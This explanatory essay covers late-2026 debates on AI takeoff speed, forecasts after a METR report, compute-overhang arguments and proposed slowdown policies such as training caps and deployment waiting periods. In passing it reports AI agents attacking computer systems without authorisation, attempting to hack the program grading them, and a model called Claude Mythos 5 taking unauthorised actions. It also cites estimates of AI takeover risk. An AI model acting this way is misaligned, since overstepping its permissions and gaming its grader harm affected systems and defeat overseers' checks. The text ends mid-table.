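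A month after Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record on that kind of measure, which, like OpenAI's, shows the company's models getting better at predicting text over time. The measure leaves out the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Progress in that stage could speed up without showing in either record, so we can't tell from them whether a takeoff is slow or the start of a fast one.

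### Earlier AGI or a faster takeoff?

A week after METR's report, Tom Davidson updated strongly towards short timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He breaks the feedback loop into three links.

1. **Better AI provides more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in AI's abilities recently produced a lot more useful labour.
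2. **More labour produces more research in total.** Here Davidson updated only a little. Research has sped up about twofold without running out of chips for experiments, so the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks are wrong. A bottleneck that appears at four or ten times the old speed is still possible, and Davidson always found that version more plausible.
3. **More research produces better AI.** Some recent progress came from improvements that happened to be easy, such as reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts). That makes this link look slightly stronger.

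The report remains relevant even if AI did not cause the acceleration. If progress doubled without much help from AI, then research is yielding more than expected, and the third link must be stronger instead.

The first two links support Davidson's conclusion well. But the report covers a period when AI helped human researchers, and the dispute about takeoff is over what happens when AI replaces them.

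A smooth record can settle little about whether a feedback loop is fast or slow, as a small calculation shows. Suppose AI took 12 months to double the speed of research, and each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before in the fast case and 1.2 times as long in the slow case, the ratios used earlier. Eight and a half months after the first doubling, research runs at four times its original speed in the fast case and about three times in the slow one. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish three from four reliably. A little over 14 months after the first doubling, the speeds are eight and four times the original. The difference would then be obvious, but the fast case would be only about four months from its next doubling.

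### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report greatly surprised the AI Futures Project. Even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. That pace is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

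Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, including these:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

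The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the data come from one company and METR's report was the biggest single influence. When a model puts the chance of a measurement below 4%, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. If AI's real contribution is 1.3-fold, much of the case for such a large change in the forecast disappears. The forecasters couldn't decide why their model had gone wrong.

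Mowshowitz thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast their research was going.

Patel changed his forecast more than most. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His main reason was AI's performance in mathematics. AI does best on well-defined problems where persistence and wide knowledge help, and Patel thinks AI research has more of these than mathematics does. If a lab can measure that a training method improved the model, it doesn't need a beautiful theory of why the method works.

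That argument is reasonable for finding improvements to existing methods but less convincing for research taste, since a full-scale experiment costs far more than checking a proof. Patel also cites Anthropic's internal figures. The company explains its measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and by its count Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" depends on the company's own classification, but a rise that large is hard to explain by classification alone.

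Erdil remained unconvinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo from late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040. The two agreed that the difference wasn't huge, and for planning purposes they seem right. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years would have been an extreme view when Erdil argued for multi-decade timelines in 2025.

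### Christiano's new forecast

Christiano's forecast attracted the most attention because he had been the best-known defender of gradual takeoff for eight years. In the November interview, he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He had just joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. He also said the labs should stop their work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

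This is a partial concession to Yudkowsky, but only on one point. A slow takeoff on Christiano's test needs four years of growth at about 19% a year, and nothing like that has happened. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and economic growth then explodes, takeoff will have been fast by Christiano's own definition.

In 2021, Kokotajlo had noticed the tension between short timelines and a slow takeoff. Christiano's view implied that if AGI arrived in 2030, the world economy would double between 2025 and 2028. Christiano had reportedly agreed in conversation that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. He mostly took this as a reason to doubt short timelines, while Kokotajlo doubted a slow takeoff instead. Developments since then have fit Kokotajlo's view better.

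Christiano's account of how AI would get there has done much better. He expected AI to speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, then radically, and METR seems to have measured the second stage. In his 2021 illustration, all the later doublings of research speed fit into the year after the first. If the first is happening about now, that year ends in late 2027. He made up the intervals, and one company isn't the whole field, so the match shouldn't count for much as a forecast. But the illustration does show that he could expect a gradual start and a very rapid finish without contradicting himself.

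His new forecast therefore supports short timelines with a fast takeoff over the slow takeoff he used to think more likely, but it doesn't support a sudden one. It is also partly the same evidence as METR's report, since he was speaking less than two weeks after the report came out. Whether the takeoff counts as fast still depends on how it is measured. If AI could first readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in the middle of 2025, and AGI arrived at the end of 2027, takeoff by Davidson's measure would last two and a half years, only slightly less than the three years he predicted in 2023.

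## Can delaying AI make takeoff faster?

The forecasts that put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but by late 2026 many people wanted to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legal speed limits on AI development, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. A day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Both plans face the old objection that if a rule holds back one input to AI while the others pile up, takeoff could be faster once the rule ends.

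### What piles up

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule limits something AI needs, such as the size of training runs.
2. The other inputs keep growing. Factories make more and better chips, researchers find better algorithms, and companies raise money.
3. The rule ends, or somebody gets round it.
4. Labs use everything that has piled up at once, and AI improves much faster than it would have without the rule.

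The stock that labs can suddenly use is the overhang. It can consist of hardware, algorithms or money.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that leading labs have only part of the world's AI chips, so some hardware is unused by them even without a rule. Chips can also be scarce for training AI but plentiful for running it. A comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. This mismatch grows with model size, because a model three times larger takes roughly nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run. The longer a rule limits training but not chips, therefore, the more copies of the next model can run as soon as it exists.

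Unused algorithmic improvements accumulate if researchers can discover them in small experiments but can't yet use them at full scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many past innovations would have fitted under various caps on computing power, and concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that better algorithms come from experiments that use a lot of computing power. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon.

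The two papers conflict less than they seem to over a cap on the size of training runs. Under such a cap, labs could still use their growing stock of chips for small experiments, so on either view they should keep finding better algorithms. They would use many of these in permitted models immediately, and only the algorithms that need very large runs would have to wait.

OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A hundredfold increase from that level would cost $5 trillion a year, so a jump that large is hardly possible any more.

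### A three-year cap

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to cause rapid progress later. The limit must end suddenly, or labs must suddenly evade it. Progress must also be able to catch up to where it would have been without the limit. If labs can only resume at their old rate, a three-year pause just delays everything by three years.

Suppose a rule freezes training runs at today's size for three years, while the computing power available for a run grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI derives from OpenAI's forecast of its data-centre capacity in 2027. When the rule ends, a lab could make its next run about 16 times larger (2.5³ ≈ 15.6).

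The table shows when training runs reach 10 and 25 times today's size. For simplicity, it ignores algorithms.

| | 10 times today's size | 25 times today's size | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Year 2.5 | Year 3.5 | 12 months |
| Cap, then back on the old path within six months | Year 3.4 | Year 3.5 | Under 2 months |
| Cap, then back on the old path within two years | Year 4.0 | Year 4.4 | 5 months |
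| Cap, then growth at the old rate | Year 5.5 | Year 6.5 | 12 months |

Catching up can at most return AI to its old path, so this kind of overhang doesn't make AI arrive earlier than it would have without a cap. But it does fit the same gains into less time. In the second row, labs reach 25 times today's size on the same date as they would without a cap, but they get through the last part in under two months instead of a year. If AI becomes dangerous during that stretch, people have about ten fewer months to study it, though they also have about ten more months before the stretch begins.

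Delay can make takeoff faster even without one giant training run. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A lab that pauses for a year at the start therefore resumes at twice the research speed. By Gan's formula, it finishes in month 23, only five months late, and development takes 11 months instead of 18.

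In Gan's scenario, this faster takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, because the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level. A year's pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab spends that year with a more dangerous model. These results assume that moving up a level is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about overhang usually believe that moving up faster is more dangerous. If they're right, the early pause could also raise the risk.

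### Whether labs could catch up

A lab that wants to train a model 16 times larger needs a data centre that can hold the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that building a data centre of more than a gigawatt takes around two years, and gives an example of one that may take four or five. Significantly upgrading a chip factory also takes about two years. Labs could catch up within months only if somebody had built the data centres during the cap, perhaps to serve customers.

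Labs would also lack experience with large training runs. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the lab did a run of 10^27 operations a year earlier. A cap also interrupts the feedback loops that Christiano expected to bring AGI sooner, and the lab can't recover all the lost time just by buying more chips.

This objection to full catch-up was stronger when Stein-Perlman made it in 2023. A cap on new training runs leaves existing models in use, and by late 2026 those models were already speeding up AI research. Labs could use them to look for better algorithms during the three years, with more chips to run them on each year. Stein-Perlman doubted that labs would find algorithms much faster if they couldn't do larger runs, because people who build big training systems can't easily switch to a different kind of research. That doubt is less persuasive when AI systems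 can do the research, since a lab can turn spare chips directly into more research labour.

### Whether the chips would keep coming

The second step of the argument assumes that the pause barely affects chip production. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (August 2023) disputes this. If labs stopped doing larger training runs, they would want fewer chips, so manufacturers would invest less in new designs and factories. Labs would also spend less on research and on the engineering that large runs need, and fewer people would enter the field. A spike is much more likely if a rule limits one input while the rest keep growing as before.

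The post also cites the chip shortage at the time as strong evidence against a sudden jump. This argument seems weak, because if customers are queueing for chips, losing some of them might shorten the queue without reducing production. The author answered that manufacturers who were cautious during a boom would be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

A lot depends on what the rule lets companies sell. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep earning money from existing models and have a reason to keep buying chips. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might also prepare training data in advance, and that human researchers would continue making models cheaper to run. Hsiao's *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*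 (September 2026) described labs struggling to secure enough infrastructure for fast-growing demand, even as their leaders called for a slowdown.

The argument that delaying AI would weaken demand for chips was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A ban on using advanced AI would still hurt chip makers badly, but a ban on training larger models might hardly affect them for several years.

### Harmful, or only less helpful

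*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people confuse the claim that a pause does harm with the claim that it helps less than its length suggests. The table shows how much the two claims can differ.

If labs return to the old path within six months, the cap adds about ten months before training runs reach 10 times today's size and removes about ten months afterwards, so it does harm if a later month is worth more than an earlier one. If labs need two years to return, the cap adds 18 months and removes seven, so it does harm only if a later month is worth more than about two and a half earlier ones. If growth resumes at the old rate but labs never return to the old path, the cap adds three years and removes nothing.

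The cap also delays AGI longer if AGI is close. Suppose AGI needs a training run only 2.5 times as large as today's, which labs would reach in a year without the cap. Even with the fastest catch-up in the table, a three-year cap delays AGI by more than two years.

The post adds that for a delay to speed up takeoff, labs must use up the overhang much faster than takeoff would have happened anyway. A sudden rebound could remove most of a ten-year takeoff, but if takeoff would last only eight months without a pause, a rebound can't remove more than that. People who expect a very fast takeoff therefore have less to fear from overhang, although they may think those few months are especially valuable.

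Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares reject the argument more completely in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who wanted to keep AI close to the limits of the available hardware, as Altman did in 2023. They give several reasons why this wouldn't keep takeoff gradual:

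- An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips. Thousands of faster copies could soon follow. A human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a data centre uses as much as a small city, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient.
- The end of training frees hardware to run a great many copies of the finished model.
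- Nobody knows how to make AI reliably care about what its designers intend, and building smarter AI as early as possible doesn't solve that problem.

The first two points show that racing wouldn't remove the overhang, but pausing could still make it bigger, since three more years of chip production would allow more copies in either case. The third point matters more for deciding whether to pause. If researchers can't make AI safe by studying each new model as it appears, losing some months with advanced models does much less harm than proponents of the overhang argument assume.

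### Pauses in other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents. A precedent would show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend because some important input had kept improving. None of the cases fitted well.

The land speed record came closest to catching up with its old trend after a delay. The Second World War halted progress in 1939, and the record rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could rarely get these engines before 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again, without quite returning to the old trend. Record-breaking cars have also never attracted much money, so they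 are a poor guide to what AI companies would do.

Progress in fibre-optic cables stalled and then sped up, but the stall came from the next generation needing three technical changes at once, not from a deliberate delay. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that manufacturing improvements built up during the ban and suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. Biologists paused experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) in 1974, but strict guidelines replaced the pause only a year later.

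Heninger explains the lack of examples partly by noting that governments and regulators rarely remove a ban completely, as the DNA case illustrates. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people and reduces demand for the technology's inputs. AI companies probably depend less on investors' hopes than they did in 2023, because they now have so many paying customers.

A commenter on AI Impacts objected that many technologies have no overhang because progress depends on research into the technology itself. AI might instead depend mostly on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not labs are allowed to build larger models. Inputs can pile up and then get used quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the web's rapid spread to the computers and modems that many people already had. But this was rapid adoption of an invention that no ban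 had delayed.

Readers of Heninger's search later proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The great powers agreed at the Washington Naval Conference to limit battleships, and the limits lapsed in 1936. The US Navy grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, according to one set of figures. Aircraft had improved greatly while the treaties were in force, so the carriers the US then built were far more useful than earlier ones would have been.

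Heninger found that the data seemed to show an overhang for the US, possibly for Italy, and for none of the other great powers. But the figures mixed warships with support ships and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The US would also have built a huge fleet for a war with Japan even without a treaty. The navies are better evidence of how countries get around limits. Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan withdrew.

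Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. The search suggests that rebounds are rare, but it is weaker evidence about how often a pause leads to one, because very few technologies have been completely banned and then had the ban end.

### What the rule limits and how it ends

Whether a delay creates an overhang depends largely on which input it restricts. Stein-Perlman points out that a cap on training runs might create one, but making computing power more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas doesn't. If a rule also halted chip production, the hardware in the example would stop growing, though algorithms could still improve.

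The length of a pause matters partly because a growing overhang makes the pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop improving their AI. At first, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. Because computing power keeps growing, after two years it would need less than six months. The other country has less time to notice and respond, and preventing cheating requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring is half as expensive.

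These numbers are illustrative, but they show that Stein-Perlman's two conditions aren't independent, because the more progress could catch up, the more tempting it is to end the pause suddenly. This problem could be serious under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement, because it would pause AI for five years.

Spare computing power can also help a country that slows down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US can risk slowing its AI research because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which would help it regain speed later. But the same chips would make takeoff faster if the government abandoned the slowdown in a panic.

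Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, said in 2023 that if everyone shared his views, he would want the whole world to stop enhancing general AI, including work on better algorithms and on the chips most useful for large training runs. But he worried that campaigning for this might produce only a temporary ban on large runs. Companies might then find a way to scale that the ban didn't cover, or governments might accept inadequate safeguards or decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Progress could then become far faster than it would have been without a ban, and the international race could become fiercer.

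Karnofsky thought a US law that paused only larger training runs, without limiting chips or algorithms, would probably be good if it had broad public support and was intended to last until scientists could convincingly bound the risks. He thought an executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgment. He also disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

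*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes lifting a global halt only when humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. This avoids an arbitrary expiry date, but if chip production continues, labs could have a very large compute overhang when the halt ends.

A ceiling that rises gradually deals with this more directly, and Stein-Perlman recommends considering one. Suppose that after the three-year freeze in the example, the government lets training runs grow fivefold a year instead of removing the cap. Labs would take about four years to use up the overhang, and going from 10 to 25 times today's size would take seven months instead of less than two. The government could also avoid a complete freeze. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that halting AI and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, and that choosing the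 speed of development is more promising. If the government had let runs grow by half each year from the start, the possible jump after three years would be less than fivefold instead of 16-fold.

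## What different kinds of slowdown would do

A slowdown can delay AI before takeoff begins, lengthen the takeoff, or both. Forecasters have estimated these effects for several kinds of slowdown, and their estimates range from two or three days to more than a decade. They differ in large part because some slowdowns allow more research to continue than others.

### Stopping the growth of computing power

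In 2026, one of the AI Futures Model's developers used Kokotajlo's settings at the time to simulate a rule under which AI companies' computing power for experiments and training permanently stops growing on a chosen date.

Without the rule, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If growth stops at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and takeoff lasts well over five years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only a year late, but takeoff still lasts four years.

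The rule affects both periods because researchers need chips for experiments both before and after AI takes over the coding. The developer checked the 2027 result with some rough arithmetic:

1. Computing power for experiments is growing about threefold a year and the human workforce about twofold, though the model expects both to slow by 2030.
2. Ten times as much computing power raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Ten times as many people raise it only about 1.7-fold.
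3. Computing power therefore supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort, and the rule removes that part.
4. Research effort keeps growing, but more slowly. Averaged over 12 years, software improves about half as fast as it would have.
5. Training runs also stop getting bigger, which removes roughly the other half of AI progress. That leaves about a quarter of the old speed, so three years of progress take 12.

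Two years matter so much because the rule stops companies from adding chips but doesn't take away the ones they have. Companies that stop in 2029 keep everything they added in 2027 and 2028, and by then they are only about 14 months from the Automated Coder. The shortage slows research more after the Automated Coder arrives, when coding labour is plentiful and chips are the main constraint.

The earlier halt adds nine years before the Automated Coder and at least three and a half after it. The later halt adds one year before it and nearly three after. So someone who cares mainly about time during takeoff gives up little of it by waiting until 2029, provided they can be sure of acting then.

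The simulation's dates are already outdated because Lifland and colleagues now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A halt in January 2027 would therefore probably resemble the simulated 2029 halt. It would come too late to delay automated coding by much, but it could still make takeoff several times longer.

People who discussed the idea disagreed about how much it would lengthen timelines. One expected that even a worldwide end to chip production would lengthen them by a factor of only 1.3 to 3, because enough chips already exist. That person also thought better algorithms would eventually let a single machine do what now takes a data centre. The simulation also assumes that the rule lasts forever, so it doesn't show how an overhang would affect takeoff if the rule ended.

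### Pausing research while spending continues

A pause on software research holds back the other main input. Riché (2023) argues in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* that such a pause could make takeoff faster.

The model adds three quantities on a logarithmic scale: how much a developer spends, how much computing each dollar buys, and how much ability the software gets from that computing. Each can improve only so far. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level, so a developer who reaches it with worse software must spend more or have better chips.

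Suppose takeoff starts at 10 points and software can contribute at most 9. Without a pause, software contributes 5 of the 10 and has 4 left. If a government pauses software research while spending and chips keep growing, software might contribute only 3, leaving 6. In the model, software improves much faster than spending or chips once AI does the research, and its speed is proportional to how much improvement remains. After the pause, software progress would therefore start out 50% faster than it would have without one.

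Riché also accounts for the extra copies of the AI that a developer with more computing power can run. In the model, a developer that spends 100 times as much can run ten times as many copies, which do about three times as much research.

Riché's simulations cover faster spending before takeoff, and the post argues that a research pause would have a similar effect. Tripling the rate at which developers use up the room for extra spending raises the peak speed of takeoff by about 10% if the simulation excludes the additional copies, and more than doubles it if the simulation includes them. The additional copies therefore account for far more of the increase than the leftover software does.

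Riché calls the model illustrative and chose several of its settings more or less arbitrarily, including one that makes improvement 100 times faster once takeoff starts. The model measures peak speed, so it doesn't show how long takeoff lasts, and it leaves out safety research during the pause. One commenter objected that the room for extra spending grows as the world makes more chips, rather than staying fixed. Developers who spend more now use up some of that room before it grows, so Riché may have underestimated the benefits.

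Another weakness is that Riché has takeoff start at a single threshold, when AI can do roughly 90% of cognitive work. AI was already speeding up research in 2026, so a pause now would also interrupt a feedback loop that has begun.

Even so, Riché's model and the simulated halts both suggest that stopping the growth of computing power would make takeoff slower. Developers would need better software to reach any given level of ability, leaving less room to improve it further, and they would have fewer chips to run copies of the AI on. Riché's warning applies to a rule that stops research while data centres keep growing.

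### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI down without stopping it. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

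In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

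The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of new models and submit them to outside testing, and he wants the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself. To do this, he suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei compares this to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

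Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström, the mathematician who objected to Bostrom's paper, calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 km/h.

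### What a waiting period would delay

Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so research slows down but doesn't stop. Suppose each new model takes six months of work at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once researchers can use it. The table shows the month in which the company finishes each model.

| Model | No wait | Two-month wait | Two-month wait with all research stopped |
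|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Third | 10.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 14 | 17.25 |

The wait doesn't affect the first model. It delays the fourth by 2.75 months, which is longer than the wait, because each delayed model delays the next. Going from the first model to the fourth takes eight months instead of just over five, so a waiting period mainly lengthens takeoff.

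The published estimates follow the same pattern. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, extended the calculation to superintelligence and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

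The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither confirms the other. Lifland's are also high estimates of the time lost, since they assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A company that had to wait only after major new models would lose less time.

The effect also depends on how fast AI is improving. In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait, in which companies would use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. It pointed out that this rule matters most if takeoff is fast. If models barely improve in nine months, researchers lose little by using an old one, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object to it.

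Uncertainty about takeoff is much larger than any of these delays. In the forum post *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by assuming that AI is slow to learn which experimental gains will be valuable in the real world. In this version, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029, but it arrives in June 2027 if AI learns this as quickly as it learns the rest of research taste. Changing one uncertain assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait.

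Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hoped for. This seems right for a 60-day wait, though Amodei offered 60 days as a starting point and proposed other restrictions too. Lifland wants a longer wait and thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

The details of a delay rule affect how much unused progress builds up during the wait. annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that companies register each version of a model with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing until the wait ends. They could keep training it during that time. annawang rejects a ban on further training, partly because it would create an overhang of unused algorithms. Allowing training avoids some of this overhang, but the company may still have a much better model ready when the wait ends.

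In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring companies to make each model public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Outsiders would then see what a model could do before it sped up research. But competitors could also learn from it. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are about four to eight months behind and owe much of their progress to copying American models and methods. If they had better models to copy, the US would have less time to slow down safely.

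### Delaying one training run

Anthropic has also put off its next large training run, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so its staff and AI models can look for better methods to use in the run. The delay also happens only once, whereas the waiting period applies to each new frontier model.

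Earlier in the year, Anthropic had already stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The pause shows that a company can choose to stop training at short notice. But if Lifland's estimate is roughly right, such pauses do little to change the date of AGI unless the company also stops the surrounding research.

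### Moving chips from research to customers

A government could instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In the example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log every job they ran on their chips, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

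Going from 66% to 20% cuts the computing power for research by a factor of 3.3. If a tenfold cut in computing power reduces research effort 2.5-fold, as in the arithmetic above, research effort would fall to about 60% of its previous level. This estimate is rough, because chips become a tighter bottleneck as AI does more of the work, and the company would also have to shrink its training runs.

The company could reverse the change the day the rule ended, without building anything. But the possible jump would stay at 3.3-fold however long the rule lasted, unlike under a fixed cap on training runs, because the permitted amount grows with the company's total.

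*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), which Lifland co-wrote, finds that limits on computing power work about as well as waiting periods or slightly better. The limits slow research immediately, while a waiting period has its main effect later, when each new model is a bigger improvement on the last. The post says a policy would ideally combine the two. The AI Futures Project had noted in August that a constant limit adds most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, when the project thinks extra time is worth less.

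The August proposals also include a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month. This would slow companies down most when their work was most dangerous, provided independent assessors could measure the danger. A 1% limit isn't very strict, since three companies that each ran that risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months.

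### A ten-year delay

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has the longest delay of any of these proposals. The project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to Axios' *First look*, Plan A calls for a slowdown that each country can verify, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and openly. They would publish everything except the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade instead of one year. Plan A would therefore make AGI later and takeoff longer, but the decade is the writers' goal for governments, so it isn't comparable with the simulated delays.

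A long agreement also creates the largest overhang of unused computing power. The AI Futures Project admits that this could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so Plan A includes a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". The problem is smaller if the US slows down alone, because the project expects China to catch up within about a year.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite worry. AI investment depends on momentum, the post argues, so a pause would probably frighten investors and bring on an AI winter, a long period with little money or interest. In that case there would be fewer spare chips, and AGI would be delayed by far more than the length of the pause. But chips would still get cheaper, so some overhang could build up anyway. The argument is also weaker against a waiting period or a limit on research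 computing, because both let companies keep earning money from their existing models.

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief collected headlines reporting that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

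The letter doesn't set a speed limit, so there is no specific delay to estimate. The tools could still make a big difference to how disruptive a slowdown would be. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could make its own companies slow down with little preparation. An international slowdown without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because neither could otherwise check how the other was using them.

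### The measures compared

"Not modelled" in this table means that none of the estimates above covers the effect. The changes in takeoff length for the two waiting periods are approximate because they are differences between Lifland's median delays.

| Measure | Arrival | Takeoff length | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power stops growing in 2027 | Automated Coder in 2039 instead of 2030 | Over 5 years instead of 1.33 | Not modelled |
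| Computing power stops growing in 2029 | Automated Coder in 2031 instead of 2030 | 4 years instead of 1.33 | Not modelled |
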